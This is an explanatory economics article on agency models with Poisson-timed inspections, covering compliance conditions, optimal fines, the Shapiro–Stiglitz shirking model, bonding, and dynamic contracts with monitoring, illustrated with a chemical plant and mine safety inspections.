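# Monitoring intensity and compliance in agency models with Poisson-timed detection

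## Hidden effort, inspections and Poisson arrivals

Agency models with Poisson-timed detection are mathematical models in which one party, the principal, wants work done, another, the agent, does it, and evidence of neglect turns up at random moments. The pair may be an employer and a worker, or a regulator and a firm. By convention the principal is "she" and the agent "he". He would rather exert less effort, and she cannot observe his effort directly, a problem known as moral hazard. She can check on him from time to time and punish him if a check exposes neglect. Economists use these models to work out how often she has to check, in what pattern over time, and whether the compliance is worth the cost of checking.

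The running example is a chemical plant where testing relief valves, replacing corroded pipe and drilling the night crew cost the operator $600,000 a year. If he skips this work, nobody outside the plant will notice for a long time. The regulator is the principal, the operator is the agent, and skipping the work is shirking. Shirking here means any profitable departure from required conduct, from idleness to breaking a rule. American mines are a similar real case. The Mine Safety and Health Administration must inspect each surface mine twice a year and each underground mine four times, according to MSHA's *Mine Inspections*. The federal statute, published on govinfo, forbids advance notice of these inspections.

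### The Poisson process

Suppose the regulator visits at random times that follow a Poisson process with rate m, the inspection rate. The chance of a visit in any short interval of length dt is then about m × dt, two visits in the same short interval practically never happen, and the visits in one interval have no bearing on those in another. At two inspections a year, the chance of a visit on any given day is about 2/365, or half of one percent. The law on mines sets a minimum number of visits per year rather than an average rate, so m = 2 is a simplification of what a surface mine faces.

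The hazard rate of an event is the chance per unit of time that it happens now, given that it has not happened yet. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Poisson Processes* illustrate this with a bus. If buses come exactly every 16 minutes, a passenger who has waited 15 knows that one will arrive within the minute, so the hazard rate has risen sharply from zero. If the bus often breaks down, a long wait suggests a breakdown, and the hazard rate falls. Under a Poisson process, the hazard rate stays at m however long the passenger has waited, so the expected remaining wait is the same after 15 minutes as at the start. This property, called memorylessness, holds only if waiting times follow the exponential distribution, in which the chance of waiting longer than t is e^(−mt). If inspections follow a Poisson process, an operator who has seen no inspector since March therefore learns nothing from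 this about whether one will come in April.

Economists chose this process largely for convenience. In a footnote to *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, a founding paper on shirking at work, Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984) say they assume Poisson detection to give the model "a simple stationary structure". Because the future looks the same from every date, the agent faces the same problem every day, and it has to be solved only once. The analysis below relies mainly on three facts.

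*The chance of at least one arrival within a time T is 1 − e^(−mT).* If we divide T into n short pieces, the chance that none contains an arrival is about (1 − mT/n)^n, which approaches e^(−mT) as the pieces shrink. At an average of two inspections a year, the operator has a 63% chance of at least one visit in six months and an 86% chance in a year, so about one year in seven passes without an inspection.

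*The expected discount factor at the first arrival is m/(m + r).* At a discount rate of r, a dollar due at time t is worth e^(−rt) today. The first arrival falls at time t with density m × e^(−mt), and integrating the product of the two over all t gives m/(m + r). With r at 10% a year and an average of two inspections a year (m = 2), a $1 million penalty due at the next inspection has an expected present value of $952,000. If inspectors come once in five years on average (m = 0.2), it falls to $667,000. In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) express their entire condition for compliance as a requirement that such a factor stay above a threshold at every date.

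*Ending a relationship at rate q is equivalent to adding q to the discount rate.* An income of u per year that stops for good at the first arrival of a Poisson process of rate q survives to time t with probability e^(−qt). Discounting at rate r multiplies that by e^(−rt), so the stream is worth u/(r + q) today instead of u/r. At a 10% discount rate, an income of $500,000 a year is worth $5 million if it lasts forever, but only about $455,000 if it ends at a rate of once a year. The rates of independent Poisson processes add, so several risks can be combined in this way. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, a worker loses his job for unrelated reasons at rate b, and a shirker also loses it by getting caught at rate q. The shirker thus discounts the future at r + b + q and the honest worker at r + b.

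### Inspection rate and detection rate

An inspector can visit a plant and fail to detect shirking. If visits follow a Poisson process of rate m and each exposes shirking with probability p, an operator who shirks faces a detection rate of q = m × p. This follows because, as the MIT notes prove, keeping each arrival of a Poisson process of rate m with probability p, independently of the others, leaves a Poisson process of rate m × p.

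With two inspections a year, each finding shirking half the time, q = 1. An operator who shirks continuously for six months has a 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%, chance of being caught, although he should expect one visit in that time. Over a full year the chance is 63%. Four hurried visits a year that each find shirking a quarter of the time give the same q, and so the same deterrence, but may well cost the regulator a different amount.

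The assumption that inspections succeed independently matters a good deal here. If half of all operators hide their shirking perfectly and the other half cannot hide it at all, the average visit to a shirker still succeeds half the time. But inspectors will catch only 43% of the shirkers within a year, not 63%, because repeat visits to a skilled concealer never succeed. Something similar happened at Upper Big Branch, a West Virginia coal mine where an explosion killed 29 miners, as the public radio station KUNC (2011) reported. MSHA found in its investigation that the operator had staff alert mine personnel when inspectors arrived, which gave them a chance to conceal violations. The company also kept two sets of books on safety and health. The inspection rate at such a mine can be high while the detection rate is close to zero, and sending more inspectors does little to raise the detection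 rate if staff still warn of their arrival.

Counts of detected violations are a poor guide to q for another reason. In *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2024), opportunities to break a rule arise at rate λ while conditions are risky. Agents take an opportunity with probability x, and the inspector watches with intensity y at a cost proportional to y. Detections then arrive at rate λ × x × y. A year without detections may mean that agents complied, had no opportunity to break a rule, or were not being watched.

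### When complying pays

Suppose the operator considers skipping safety work for a short spell dt. He saves g × dt, where g is the flow gain from shirking, $600,000 a year in the example. With probability q × dt an inspector catches him during the spell, and he loses an amount L. Complying is at least as good for him when

q × L ≥ g.

The momentary compliance condition requires the detection rate times the loss on detection to be at least the flow gain from shirking. At q = 1, the operator complies if getting caught costs him at least $600,000. If the law caps the penalty at $300,000, the regulator needs q = 2, which means four visits a year at the same thoroughness.

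Often the punishment is the end of the relationship rather than a payment, as when a regulator withdraws the plant's licence or an employer dismisses a worker. The agent then loses his continuation value, the discounted value to him of the rest of the relationship. Suppose a complying operator earns $500,000 a year more from this plant than from his next best use of time and capital. At a 10% discount rate, his continuation value is $5 million. The momentary condition now holds if q is at least 0.12, or about one detection per eight years of shirking.

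Comparing the value of complying forever with that of shirking until caught gives the same threshold. Complying is worth u/r. Shirking brings in u + g a year, but the income ends at rate q, so by the third fact above it is worth (u + g)/(r + q). Complying is at least as good when u/r ≥ (u + g)/(r + q), which simplifies to q × (u/r) ≥ g. This is the momentary condition with the continuation value as the loss. At q = 0.12, both plans are worth exactly $5 million. Shapiro and Stiglitz derive the same inequality for a worker, where the loss is the difference in value between having the job and being unemployed, and solve it for the lowest wage that deters shirking.

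That agreement holds only in the stationary case. In general, an inspection policy must satisfy the incentive constraint, which requires that complying leave the agent at least as well off as every way of shirking, whether for an afternoon, forever, or only in the weeks after an inspection. If the detection rate and the loss are constant and inspections reveal only current conduct, it is enough to check the constraint at a single moment. If any of these assumptions fails, shirking for months can benefit the agent even if a brief lapse does not.

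Variants of the condition appear in quite different models. *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (Fallah and Jordan, 2023) studies a single-period contract with a firm that can skip a costly safety step, much like the plant in the example. The firm forfeits its payment T if a random inspection exposes the omission, which has probability β, or if the omission causes visible harm, which has probability α. It takes the safety step when T × [1 − (1 − β)(1 − α)] is at least the cost of the step, so the size of the loss is again multiplied by its probability. If the step costs $600,000, harm has a 1% chance and the payment is $5 million, the principal must inspect with a probability of about 11%. Without inspections she would have to pay $60 million, and if the project brings in less than that, no share of the proceeds will make the firm take the step. Fallah and Jordan prove more generally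 that contracts paying a fixed share require inspection when harm is rare enough.

Sometimes the principal has no inspectors and sees only accidents, which also befall careful operators. In *Accident Risk, Limited Liability and Dynamic Moral Hazard* (Biais, Mariotti and colleagues, 2008), accidents arrive at rate λ if the agent takes precautions and λ + Δλ if he does not. Because shirking raises the accident rate by only Δλ, deterring it requires that the agent lose at least the gain from shirking divided by Δλ after each accident. If skipping the safety work raises the accident rate from 0.1 to 0.3 a year, the $600,000 saving calls for a loss of $3 million per accident. A careful operator will also suffer that loss, once in ten years on average, whereas under perfect evidence he would never pay anything. Limited liability prevents the principal from taking more than the agent's continuation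 value, so an operator with less than $3 million at stake has no reason to be careful.

### Four modelling choices

Anyone who builds on the momentary condition has to make four more choices, and results that seem to contradict each other often come from different choices.

An inspection may reveal current conduct or traces of past conduct. An inspector learns about a single day by watching a crew at work, but about the past year by measuring corrosion, so the prospect of a corrosion check in June can deter neglect in March. In the model of Varas and colleagues, effort today affects a firm's quality, which persists for a while and then changes, so an inspection reveals more about recent effort than about old effort. If traces never fade, an operator who has already left some will fail the next inspection whatever he does, so he has no incentive to stop shirking before then.

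Modellers must also decide whether detection leads to a fine or ends the relationship. The law can set the size of a fine. Schlicht (1985) stressed in *Dismissal vs. Fines as a Discipline Device*, a comment on Shapiro and Stiglitz, that dismissal hurts only if the job is worth more than the alternative. An employer who relies on dismissal therefore has to pay her workers more than they could get elsewhere. The size of the threat then depends on pay, the agent's outside prospects and how long the relationship would otherwise have lasted.

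Another issue is commitment, the principal's ability to bind herself in advance to an inspection policy even when inspecting is no longer worthwhile. If the policy works, the operator complies, every visit finds a sound plant, and the regulator would save money by not inspecting. The operator can foresee this. Varas and colleagues assume commitment and suggest where it might come from: a legal duty to inspect, a long relationship in which agents stop making an effort if the principal lapses, or a large population of agents, of whom she visibly inspects a fixed share. The statutory minimum for mines is one such legal duty. Che and colleagues note that without any such device, models usually end in an equilibrium where agents break the rules just often enough to make inspecting worth its cost.

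Finally, the agent may or may not know when inspections will come. If he does, he can put the plant in order shortly before an inspection and neglect it afterwards, which Varas and colleagues call "window dressing". Banning advance notice does not prevent this if visits follow a regular pattern. Inspectors of American nursing homes arrive unannounced but on a fairly regular cycle, and Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, found that homes reduce their effort after an inspection and increase it as the next one approaches.

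## Detection, fines and the threat of dismissal, 1968 to 1984

The principal can satisfy the momentary condition, q × L ≥ g, by catching shirking often and punishing it lightly, or by catching it rarely and punishing it heavily. The second policy looks cheaper because inspections use up labour, while a fine only transfers money. Becker (1968) made this argument for law enforcement in *Crime and Punishment*, and economists have since tried to explain why so few principals make detection as rare and fines as heavy as it implies. Part of the explanation is that employers rarely fine workers and dismiss them instead.

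### Rare detection and large fines

In Becker's model, a person commits an offence if it brings him more expected utility than the best other use of his time. If the offence yields an income of Y, the probability of conviction is P and the penalty is worth F in money, his expected utility is

P × U(Y − F) + (1 − P) × U(Y).

For someone indifferent to risk, only the expected income Y − P × F matters. The loss to society has three parts: the harm from offences net of what offenders gain, the cost of catching and convicting them, and the social cost of the punishments. Suppose the state halves P and doubles F. The product P × F stays the same, so people commit the same offences, do the same harm and bear the same total punishment. Only the cost of catching and convicting them falls. Repeating the step reduces the loss again, so the loss keeps shrinking as P approaches zero and F grows.

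For the chemical plant, suppose that each visit costs the regulator $20,000 and exposes shirking half the time. A detection rate of 1 takes two visits a year, or $40,000, and a penalty of $600,000. A detection rate of 0.01 takes one visit in 50 years and costs $400 a year on average, but the penalty has to be $60 million. The operator complies under either policy and never pays. (This supposes a regulator who can commit to inspecting plants that she expects to find in order.)

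The argument works best for fines. Prison uses up guards, buildings and the offender's time. Becker estimated that the United States spent about $1 billion on probation, parole and institutions in 1965. He therefore recommended fines wherever they are feasible. If detection were certain, the right fine would equal the harm done by the marginal offence plus the cost of catching the offender.

Judges and others with experience of the courts commonly held that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. Becker showed that this can be true only if offenders like risk, because raising the probability of detection P by 1% and lowering the fine F by 1% leaves the expected penalty unchanged but makes the outcome less of a gamble. For such offenders, rare detection with a huge fine would make offences more attractive, and the cheapest policy uses moderate values of both P and F. For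 people who dislike risk, the case for extreme fines is stronger, since the gamble itself deters them.

Becker cited work by Smigel and Ehrlich, who compared American states on seven felonies and usually found that crime responded more to the probability of conviction than to the punishment. That evidence is weaker than it looks because the probability was calculated as convictions divided by offences. A state that overcounts its offences will therefore appear to have both more crime and a lower conviction rate, even if neither affects the other.

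### What limits the fine

Limited liability caps the fine at the operator's assets. If these are $3 million, q must be at least 0.2 and the regulator must visit every two and a half years on average. The cheapest way to deter the operator is to set the fine equal to all his wealth and inspect just often enough for that fine to deter him. But Polinsky and Shavell (1991), in *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals*, showed that when wealth varies, the best fine is generally below the wealth of the richest people and may be below that of most people. Inspections have to be frequent enough to deter people with little to lose, and at that frequency, fining a rich offender his whole fortune is more than deterrence requires. Excessive fines do damage if they also deter violations that are worth more to the violator than the harm they cause.

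Offenders also choose how serious an offence to commit. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler 1974, first published in 1970) gives the example of a thief who will lose a hand for stealing $5 and may as well steal $5,000. Becker later made the same point about kidnappers, who need a reason not to kill their victims. Economists call the extra penalty for the worse offence marginal deterrence. Suppose that skipping the night drills saves the operator $100,000 a year, that skipping all safety work saves $600,000, and that q is 0.2 for both. If either violation costs him his $3 million, an operator who already skips the drills has no reason to do the rest of the safety work. To keep him from skipping that too, the two penalties must differ by at least $2.5 million ($500,000/0.2). That leaves at most $500,000 for missed drills, which is just enough to deter them. Grading penalties in this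 way matters only if some operators will break the rules whatever the fine, because if the maximum penalty deterred everyone from even the smallest violation, nobody would be choosing between small and large ones.

Inspectors also make mistakes. Suppose a visit exposes a neglected plant 50% of the time but also condemns a sound one 5% of the time. Shirking then raises the chance of punishment per visit by only 45 percentage points, and the condition for compliance becomes m × 0.45 × L ≥ g. At two visits a year, L must be about $667,000, and a careful operator is wrongly made to pay it once in ten years on average. At one visit in 50 years, L must be about $67 million, and he is wrongly made to pay it once in a thousand years. His average loss is about $67,000 a year under both policies, but the second exposes him to ruin. If he dislikes risk, he will want compensation for running the plant,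 which can exceed the savings from fewer inspections. Polinsky and Shavell made this case for moderate fines in 1979. Stigler noted that false convictions also weaken deterrence directly, because they narrow the gap between the punishment an honest person can expect and the punishment an offender can expect.

Becker also allowed that judges and juries may refuse to convict if the punishment is very severe, so that a higher F makes each conviction more expensive. Eighteenth-century English law prescribed death for many lesser offences, but the authorities seldom carried it out. In Becker's figures for the seven felonies, the more serious crimes had both higher conviction rates and longer sentences, so actual punishments did not simply trade certainty for severity. His explanation was that greater harm justifies spending more on both.

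### Pay above the market wage

In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers*, Becker and Stigler (1974) proposed two ways to keep officials from taking bribes. One was to pay them more and monitor their conduct, and the other was to give them a share of the compensation that victims claim.

A two-period example, solved backward from the last period, shows how the pay scheme works. Suppose the bribe is $10,000, the chance of detection is 20%, and an official who is caught loses both the bribe and his wage and earns the market wage instead. In the last period, taking the bribe gives him an 80% chance of gaining $10,000 and a 20% chance of losing his premium over the market wage. He stays honest if 0.2 times the premium is at least 0.8 × $10,000, so the premium must be at least $40,000. In the first period, getting caught would also lose him the next period's premium.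 At 10% interest that is worth $36,364, so a first-period premium of $3,636 is enough to bring the total loss to $40,000.

The two premiums together have a present value of exactly $40,000. In Becker and Stigler's scheme, the state recovers this cost through an entrance fee that acts as a bond. The official pays $40,000 when he is hired, receives interest on it while he serves and gets the rest back at the end of an honest career. Honesty then costs the state only the market wage and the monitoring. Becker's conclusion also holds again under this scheme, because if officials can post bonds of any size, the state can make detection as rare as it likes.

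### The Shapiro–Stiglitz model

Shapiro and Stiglitz studied an employer who takes no bond and can punish shirking only by dismissal. Workers in their model are identical and indifferent to risk. Each either works, which takes effort equivalent to losing e a year in money, or shirks, which takes no effort and produces nothing. A worker leaves the job for unrelated reasons at rate b, and the employer catches a shirking worker at rate q. She dismisses every shirker she catches, because a worker whose pay she only cut would shirk again.

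Let V_N be the value of the job to a worker who works, V_S its value to one who shirks, and V_U the value of being unemployed. Each behaves like the price of an asset: interest on the value equals the income it brings plus the expected gain or loss from a change of state. At a wage of w,

r × V_N = w − e + b × (V_U − V_N)

r × V_S = w + (b + q) × (V_U − V_S).

The shirker saves e but falls into unemployment at the faster rate b + q. Subtracting r × V_U from both sides of each equation and collecting terms gives the advantage of each course over unemployment:

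V_N − V_U = (w − e − r × V_U)/(r + b)

V_S − V_U = (w − r × V_U)/(r + b + q).

The worker works if the first is at least as large as the second. Multiplying by both denominators and cancelling common terms leaves q × (w − r × V_U) ≥ e × (r + b + q), and dividing by q gives what Shapiro and Stiglitz call the no-shirking condition:

w ≥ r × V_U + e + e × (r + b)/q.

A wage equal to the first two terms on the right would be enough to make the worker accept the job if the employer could see his effort. The third term is the premium she pays because she cannot see it. At the lowest wage that satisfies the condition, V_N − V_U equals e/q, the loss on detection that the momentary condition requires. The employer pays the premium annually, and the worker discounts the payments at rate r and stops receiving them at rate b. For the payments to be worth e/q to him, the premium must be (r + b)e/q a year.

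Let e = 1, so that all sums are multiples of the annual cost of effort, and let r = 0.05, b = 0.15 and q = 2. The premium is then 0.2/2 = 0.1, and losing the job costs the worker 0.5, or half a year's effort. If q falls to 0.5, the premium rises to 0.4. Higher turnover also raises the premium, because a worker who expects to leave soon has less to lose.

### From one employer to the labour market

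So far V_U has been fixed, but it depends on how quickly a dismissed worker finds another job. Suppose that he receives a benefit of z a year while unemployed and finds work at rate a. Then

r × V_U = z + a × (V_N − V_U).

If all employers pay the lowest wage that prevents shirking, a new job is worth e/q more than unemployment, so r × V_U = z + a × e/q. Putting this into the no-shirking condition gives

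w ≥ z + e + e × (a + b + r)/q.

The faster workers find jobs, the more each employer has to pay. In a steady state, as many workers lose jobs as find them. With an unemployment rate of u, this means that b × (1 − u) = a × u, and therefore a + b = b/u. The condition becomes

w ≥ z + e + (e/q) × (b/u + r).

As the unemployment rate u approaches zero, the required wage grows without limit. Under full employment, a dismissed worker would find a new job at once, so workers would lose nothing by being dismissed and everyone would shirk.

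To see how large the effect can be, suppose that each worker produces 2 a year regardless of how many people work, and that there is no unemployment benefit. Competition for workers raises the wage to 2, and unemployment settles at the level where that wage is just high enough to prevent shirking. With the other values as before, the results are as follows.

| Detection rate q | Unemployment rate | Average time to find a job |
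|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.8% | 15 months |
| 2 | 7.7% | 7 months |
| 4 | 3.8% | 3 months |

The unemployed in this model would accept a wage below 2, but no employer will hire them for less because they would then shirk, and they cannot credibly promise not to. Shapiro and Stiglitz therefore call this unemployment involuntary. A state unemployment benefit of z = 0.2 would raise the unemployment rate at q = 2 from 7.7% to 9.7%. The benefit has this effect in the model because it makes dismissal less painful, whereas the usual explanation is that benefits weaken the incentive to look for work.

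The numbers only illustrate the mechanism, and the model leaves out much that would weaken it, such as the moving costs, lost job-specific skills and damaged reputation that can follow dismissal. Shapiro and Stiglitz accepted that where these are large, less unemployment is needed to deter shirking. They thought their mechanism was most important for lower-paid, lower-skilled manual jobs.

### Choosing between monitoring and pay

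An employer who can set q has two ways to prevent shirking. She can watch more closely, or she can pay more and watch less. Shapiro and Stiglitz describe this trade-off in general terms; the following calculation is an illustration built on their model. Suppose that each unit of q costs κ per worker per year, and that a single employer is too small to affect V_U. She then minimises the part of her costs that depends on q:

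e × (r + b)/q + κ × q.

The first term is the wage premium and the second the monitoring bill. Raising q slightly reduces the premium at a rate of e × (r + b)/q² and adds κ to the bill. Setting the two equal gives the cheapest detection rate:

q* = √(e × (r + b)/κ).

With e = 1, r + b = 0.2 and κ = 0.05, q* = √4 = 2. The premium and the monitoring bill are 0.1 each. They are always equal at the optimum in this example, because the premium is proportional to 1/q and the monitoring bill to q. If effort costs $20,000 a year, the employer spends $2,000 on the premium and $2,000 on monitoring. Halving or doubling q would raise the total from $4,000 to $5,000.

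Because of the square root, the best detection rate changes less than proportionally with costs. If a camera system cuts κ to a quarter, the employer doubles q, and both the premium and her monitoring bill fall by half. If turnover and impatience together quadruple, q* and the premium both double. The formula assumes that the cost of detection rises in proportion to q. If supervisors catch the obvious cases first and each further unit of q costs more than the last, the employer will respond even less.

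The cheapest choice for one employer may not be best for all of them, because each takes V_U as given even though their joint decisions determine it. Shapiro and Stiglitz found that if output is proportional to employment, as in the table above, competing employers monitor too much and employ too many people. With somewhat fewer jobs, workers would fear dismissal more, and employers could spend less on monitoring. A tax on monitoring, returned to employers as a lump sum, would therefore increase welfare.

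The gain appears small. If each worker produces 2 and monitoring costs 0.05 per unit of q, employers choose q = 2, pay a wage of 1.9 and leave 8.6% of workers unemployed. Reducing q to 1.8 everywhere raises the wage to 1.91 and unemployment to 9.4%. Income net of effort, averaged over the whole labour force, rises by about 0.1%.

### The bonding objection

All these results depend on the employer taking no bond. A worker could instead deposit a sum when hired, earn interest on it and forfeit it if the employer catches him shirking. A deposit of e/q gives him as much to lose as the wage premium did. With effort worth $20,000 a year and q = 2, the deposit is $10,000. The employer can then pay the market wage, which removes the reason for unemployment.

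Carmichael pressed this objection in a 1985 comment on Shapiro and Stiglitz. If a job is worth more than unemployment, the unemployed will offer to pay for it, and employers can raise the fee until new workers are indifferent between taking the job and staying unemployed. The premium would still deter shirking after hiring, because the worker cannot get the fee back, but unemployment would no longer be involuntary. As the economist Lanny Arvan restates the point, Shapiro and Stiglitz assumed high wages by ruling out bonds from the start, rather than deriving them from their model.

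Shapiro and Stiglitz had anticipated part of this in 1984. Many workers cannot afford a bond, especially when q is low and the bond has to be large. Borrowing the money does not help if the worker can escape the debt through bankruptcy, since he then has as little to lose as before. Their more fundamental objection to bonds is that the employer can cheat too. Once she holds $10,000 of a worker's money, she gains by accusing him of shirking, and a court cannot easily establish whether he did. Pay that rises with seniority has the same defect, because it amounts to a bond that the employer repays late in the worker's career. She can keep the bond by dismissing him just before the higher pay begins.

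Concern for her reputation restrains the employer somewhat, but Shapiro and Stiglitz doubted that it would be enough, since applicants seldom know how many past dismissals were fair. Arvan finds that if something does limit the employer's gain from cheating, bonding becomes feasible and the employer can capture most of the surplus from the job. The dispute therefore depends largely on how well outsiders can keep an employer honest. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) traced the unemployment in the Shapiro–Stiglitz model to the same problem. Courts cannot enforce a promise of effort or a promise to keep a good worker, so each side must find it worthwhile to keep its word.

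### The monitoring puzzle

If bonds were unlimited, employers would hardly need to monitor. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (Dickens, Katz and colleagues, 1989) sets this out in a one-period model. Even an employer who spends nothing on monitoring will notice some shirking in the course of ordinary management. She minimizes her costs by paying the market wage, spending nothing on monitoring and taking a bond equal to the gain from shirking divided by the small chance that she notices it. If she would notice 1% of shirkers, the bond has to be 100 times the gain.

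In practice, employers spend heavily on monitoring. Dickens and colleagues estimated from a 1983 survey that about 7% of American private-sector workers outside farming were supervisors or inspectors. Supervisors also organise production, so this figure overstates the effort devoted to catching shirkers. Security spending is clearer evidence. American businesses spent about $12 billion a year on security, and employee crime was a major concern in setting those budgets. Bank of America used 20 people and about $1 million a year to monitor 3,500 employees in its credit card division. Companies also commonly check every expense claim, although spot checks with severe penalties would be cheaper.

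Employees still shirk and steal. Estimates of employee theft ranged from $15 billion to $56 billion a year. Some of this theft may be a form of pay, as when staff drink the wine left over from a company function. But that would not explain why operators slept in the control room of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, since the resulting shutdown cost the owners about $14 million a month in replacement power, far more than an employer would choose to spend on such a reward.

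Dickens and colleagues considered several explanations and found most of them incomplete. Mistaken accusations are a reason for smaller bonds and more careful monitoring, but Dickens and colleagues cited theoretical work showing that an employer with reasonably accurate tests and large penalties still needs only minimal monitoring. They added that workers strongly opposed monitoring by computer, which would be odd if more accurate monitoring mainly protected the innocent. That evidence is weaker, because workers may also value privacy or a slower pace.

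A lack of savings cannot be the whole explanation either. It would limit the size of bonds, but employers could still take whatever cash new workers have, and they rarely take any. Employer dishonesty also does not seem to set the limit in most firms. If it did, large established firms should pay lower wages than small ones, because their reputations make them safer holders of a bond, but they pay higher wages. However, large firms may also find their workers harder to watch, and a higher κ raises the premium in the square-root example, so the wage comparison does not rule out dishonesty as a constraint.

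Carmichael suggested that a third party could receive forfeited bonds, so that the employer would gain nothing from a false accusation. Baseball teams do something similar when they give players' fines to charity. Dickens and colleagues replied that an employer could still threaten to send a worker's money to the Red Cross unless the worker accepted a lower wage or worked harder.

A better explanation is that English and American courts refuse to enforce contract terms they regard as penalties, meaning payments well above the damage a breach causes. When detection is rare, a fine has to be that large to deter shirking. Courts generally do not treat dismissal as a penalty, even if it costs the worker more than the shirking cost the firm, so employers can use it where they could not enforce a large bond. Dickens and colleagues also saw a weakness in this explanation. They found few employment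 lawsuits over the rule, though there should have been many if employers had wanted larger penalties than it allowed.

Dickens and colleagues gave most weight to morale. Managers hesitate to impose punishments that seem out of proportion, and a demand for a bond tells honest workers that the employer distrusts them. Workers who resent this may do less than they would have done voluntarily. The same reasoning helps answer Carmichael's question about entrance fees. In a survey by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, a substantial majority of households considered it unfair to auction a job among qualified candidates. Fees also make it harder to recruit good people quickly. However, Dickens and colleagues offered the morale explanation only as a suspicion and did not measure how much output a firm would lose by demanding a bond.

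Any effective limit on bonds forces the employer to return to higher pay, monitoring or both. If workers also differ in how readily they shirk and she cannot tell them apart, deterring all of them may cost more than it saves. In that case she will tolerate some shirking and screen applicants, as firms in the 1980s did with background checks, psychological tests and lie detectors.

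## Contracts that keep a record and buy monitoring, 2008 to 2022

In the Shapiro–Stiglitz model, a worker's wage and the threat of dismissal don't depend on his past performance. A principal who keeps records can do better by improving a worker's prospects after a good spell, reducing them after a bad one, and monitoring him only when his record warrants it. Between 2008 and 2022, economists worked out the cheapest contracts of this kind in continuous time.

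In these contracts the principal pays the agent, so in the example the principal is now the owner of the chemical plant and the agent is a contractor who runs it for her. She gives him $600,000 a year for safety work, but he can neglect the work and keep the money. As before, accidents arrive at a rate of 0.1 a year if he does the work and 0.3 a year if he does not. The owner sees every accident, but she cannot see the work or make him pay for the damage.

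### One number for the whole record

The contractor's record is a list of the dates of past accidents, and his pay could depend on that list in any number of ways. Spear and Srivastava showed in 1987 that the principal needs to track only the agent's continuation value W, also called his promised value, which here is the expected discounted worth of his future pay. Suppose one contractor had an accident last month, another had two some years ago, and W is now $4 million for both. The same future payments would motivate either of them at the same cost, so the owner gains nothing by treating them differently. Sannikov adapted the method to continuous time in 2008, and Chen, Sun and Xiao (2020), in *Optimal Monitoring Schedule in Dynamic Contracts*, credit him with the foundation for the models that followed.

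In Sannikov's model, output follows a Brownian motion, a path that fluctuates continuously, and effort raises its trend. Biais, Mariotti and colleagues (2010), in *Large risks, limited liability, and dynamic moral hazard*, applied the method to rare, large losses that arrive by a Poisson process. As in the simpler accident model above, each accident must cost the agent at least the gain from shirking divided by Δλ. Here the cost is a cut in W. If h is the size of the cut, he works if

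h × Δλ ≥ g, or equivalently h ≥ g/Δλ.

The minimum penalty per accident, g/Δλ, will be called β here, and at the plant it is again $3 million. A contract with a memory also has to settle how W moves between accidents, and the definition of W leaves little choice about that. Its value now must equal the pay the contractor receives during the next short spell plus the discounted value he can expect at the end of it. If ℓ is the rate of pay, ρ his discount rate, λ the accident rate when he works, and dW the change in W when no accident happens, then

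W = ℓ × dt + (1 − ρ × dt) × (W + dW − λ × dt × h).

Dropping the terms in dt² gives the law of motion of W between accidents:

dW/dt = ρ × W + λ × h − ℓ.

At each accident, W falls by h. The first term on the right is interest on what the owner owes the contractor. The second compensates him for the accidents that will happen even if he does all the work. At the plant these cost him $300,000 a year on average, so the owner has to credit him with that amount in every year without an accident. Chen and colleagues call this credit an information rent, since she would not owe it if she could see the work. The last term is what she pays him now, which reduces what she owes him.

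Biais and colleagues find that the principal should set h at exactly β, because larger swings in W reduce her payoff without increasing effort. She should also hold back all pay until W reaches a ceiling, because after an accident she can withdraw only money that she has promised but not yet paid. But in their model delay makes pay less valuable to the agent, who is less patient than the principal, and the two effects balance at the ceiling. If the two are equally patient, she would want to postpone payment forever, so models of that case impose a ceiling by assumption.

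In the plant example, suppose both parties discount at 10% a year and the ceiling is $7 million. At the ceiling, the owner pays the contractor $1 million a year, which is $700,000 of interest plus the $300,000 credit, and W stays constant. An accident reduces W to $4 million and stops his pay. After t years without another accident, W has grown to 7 × e^(0.1t) − 3, in millions of dollars, and it reaches the ceiling again after 3.6 years.

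### When bad luck is enough

Suppose a second accident happens one year after the first. By then W has recovered to $4.74 million, and the accident cuts it to $1.74 million. Limited liability prevents W from falling below zero, so a third accident could not cost the contractor the necessary $3 million. If nothing else changed, he would start to shirk.

Biais and colleagues let the principal respond by shrinking the project, and assume that profits, losses and the gain from shirking are proportional to its size. If the owner cuts the plant to 58% of its capacity, the minimum penalty falls to 58% of $3 million, or $1.74 million, and the contractor again has just enough to lose. The owner has to shrink the plant after any accident that happens when W is below 2β, here $6 million. If the first accident happens when W is at its ceiling, W then stays below $6 million for two and a half years. A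 contractor who never neglects the safety work still has a 22% chance of another accident in that time.

The contract has given him a reason to work at every moment, so the owner can infer that both accidents were bad luck. She would now earn more by leaving the plant at full size. But if he expected her to be lenient, an accident would cost him less than $3 million, and he would no longer find it worthwhile to prevent one. Biais and colleagues therefore assume that she can commit to the whole contract, including the parts that hurt both sides after an accident.

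She could also hold a lottery that closes the plant with a probability of 42% and otherwise leaves it at full size. In their model, the lottery is worth exactly as much to her as downsizing. In Myerson's model of a similar problem in political economy, the principal instead replaces the agent with some probability. In Brownian models such as Sannikov's, W moves continuously until it reaches zero, so both sides can see liquidation coming. With Poisson accidents, W climbs for years and then drops by $3 million at once, so the downsizing comes without warning.

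Biais and colleagues find that the principal should generally invest in expanding the project only after a long enough run without losses, because the agent gains more from shirking on a larger project. She should start expanding before she starts paying the agent, since delaying pay does less harm while the total to be shared is growing. If she can expand the project only very slowly, repeated downsizing eventually shrinks it towards nothing. But if investment is cheap and losses are rare, the project can grow without limit. With one loss in twenty years on average and an agent who discounts at 10%, a maximum growth rate of 2% a year is enough for this to happen.

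### Detection that puts the promise at risk

Downsizing wastes a profitable plant, so the principal might prefer to check whether the agent is working. *Optimal dynamic contracts with moral hazard and costly monitoring* (Piskorski and Westerfield, 2016) adds monitoring to a Brownian model. The principal checks on the agent at random times that follow a Poisson process, whose rate she adjusts over time. If she catches him shirking, she may end the contract, and he then loses W.

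It is easy to carry the idea over to accidents. A contractor who shirks now faces two risks, since accidents that cost him h become more frequent by Δλ and the owner catches him at rate q. He works if

Δλ × h + q × W ≥ g.

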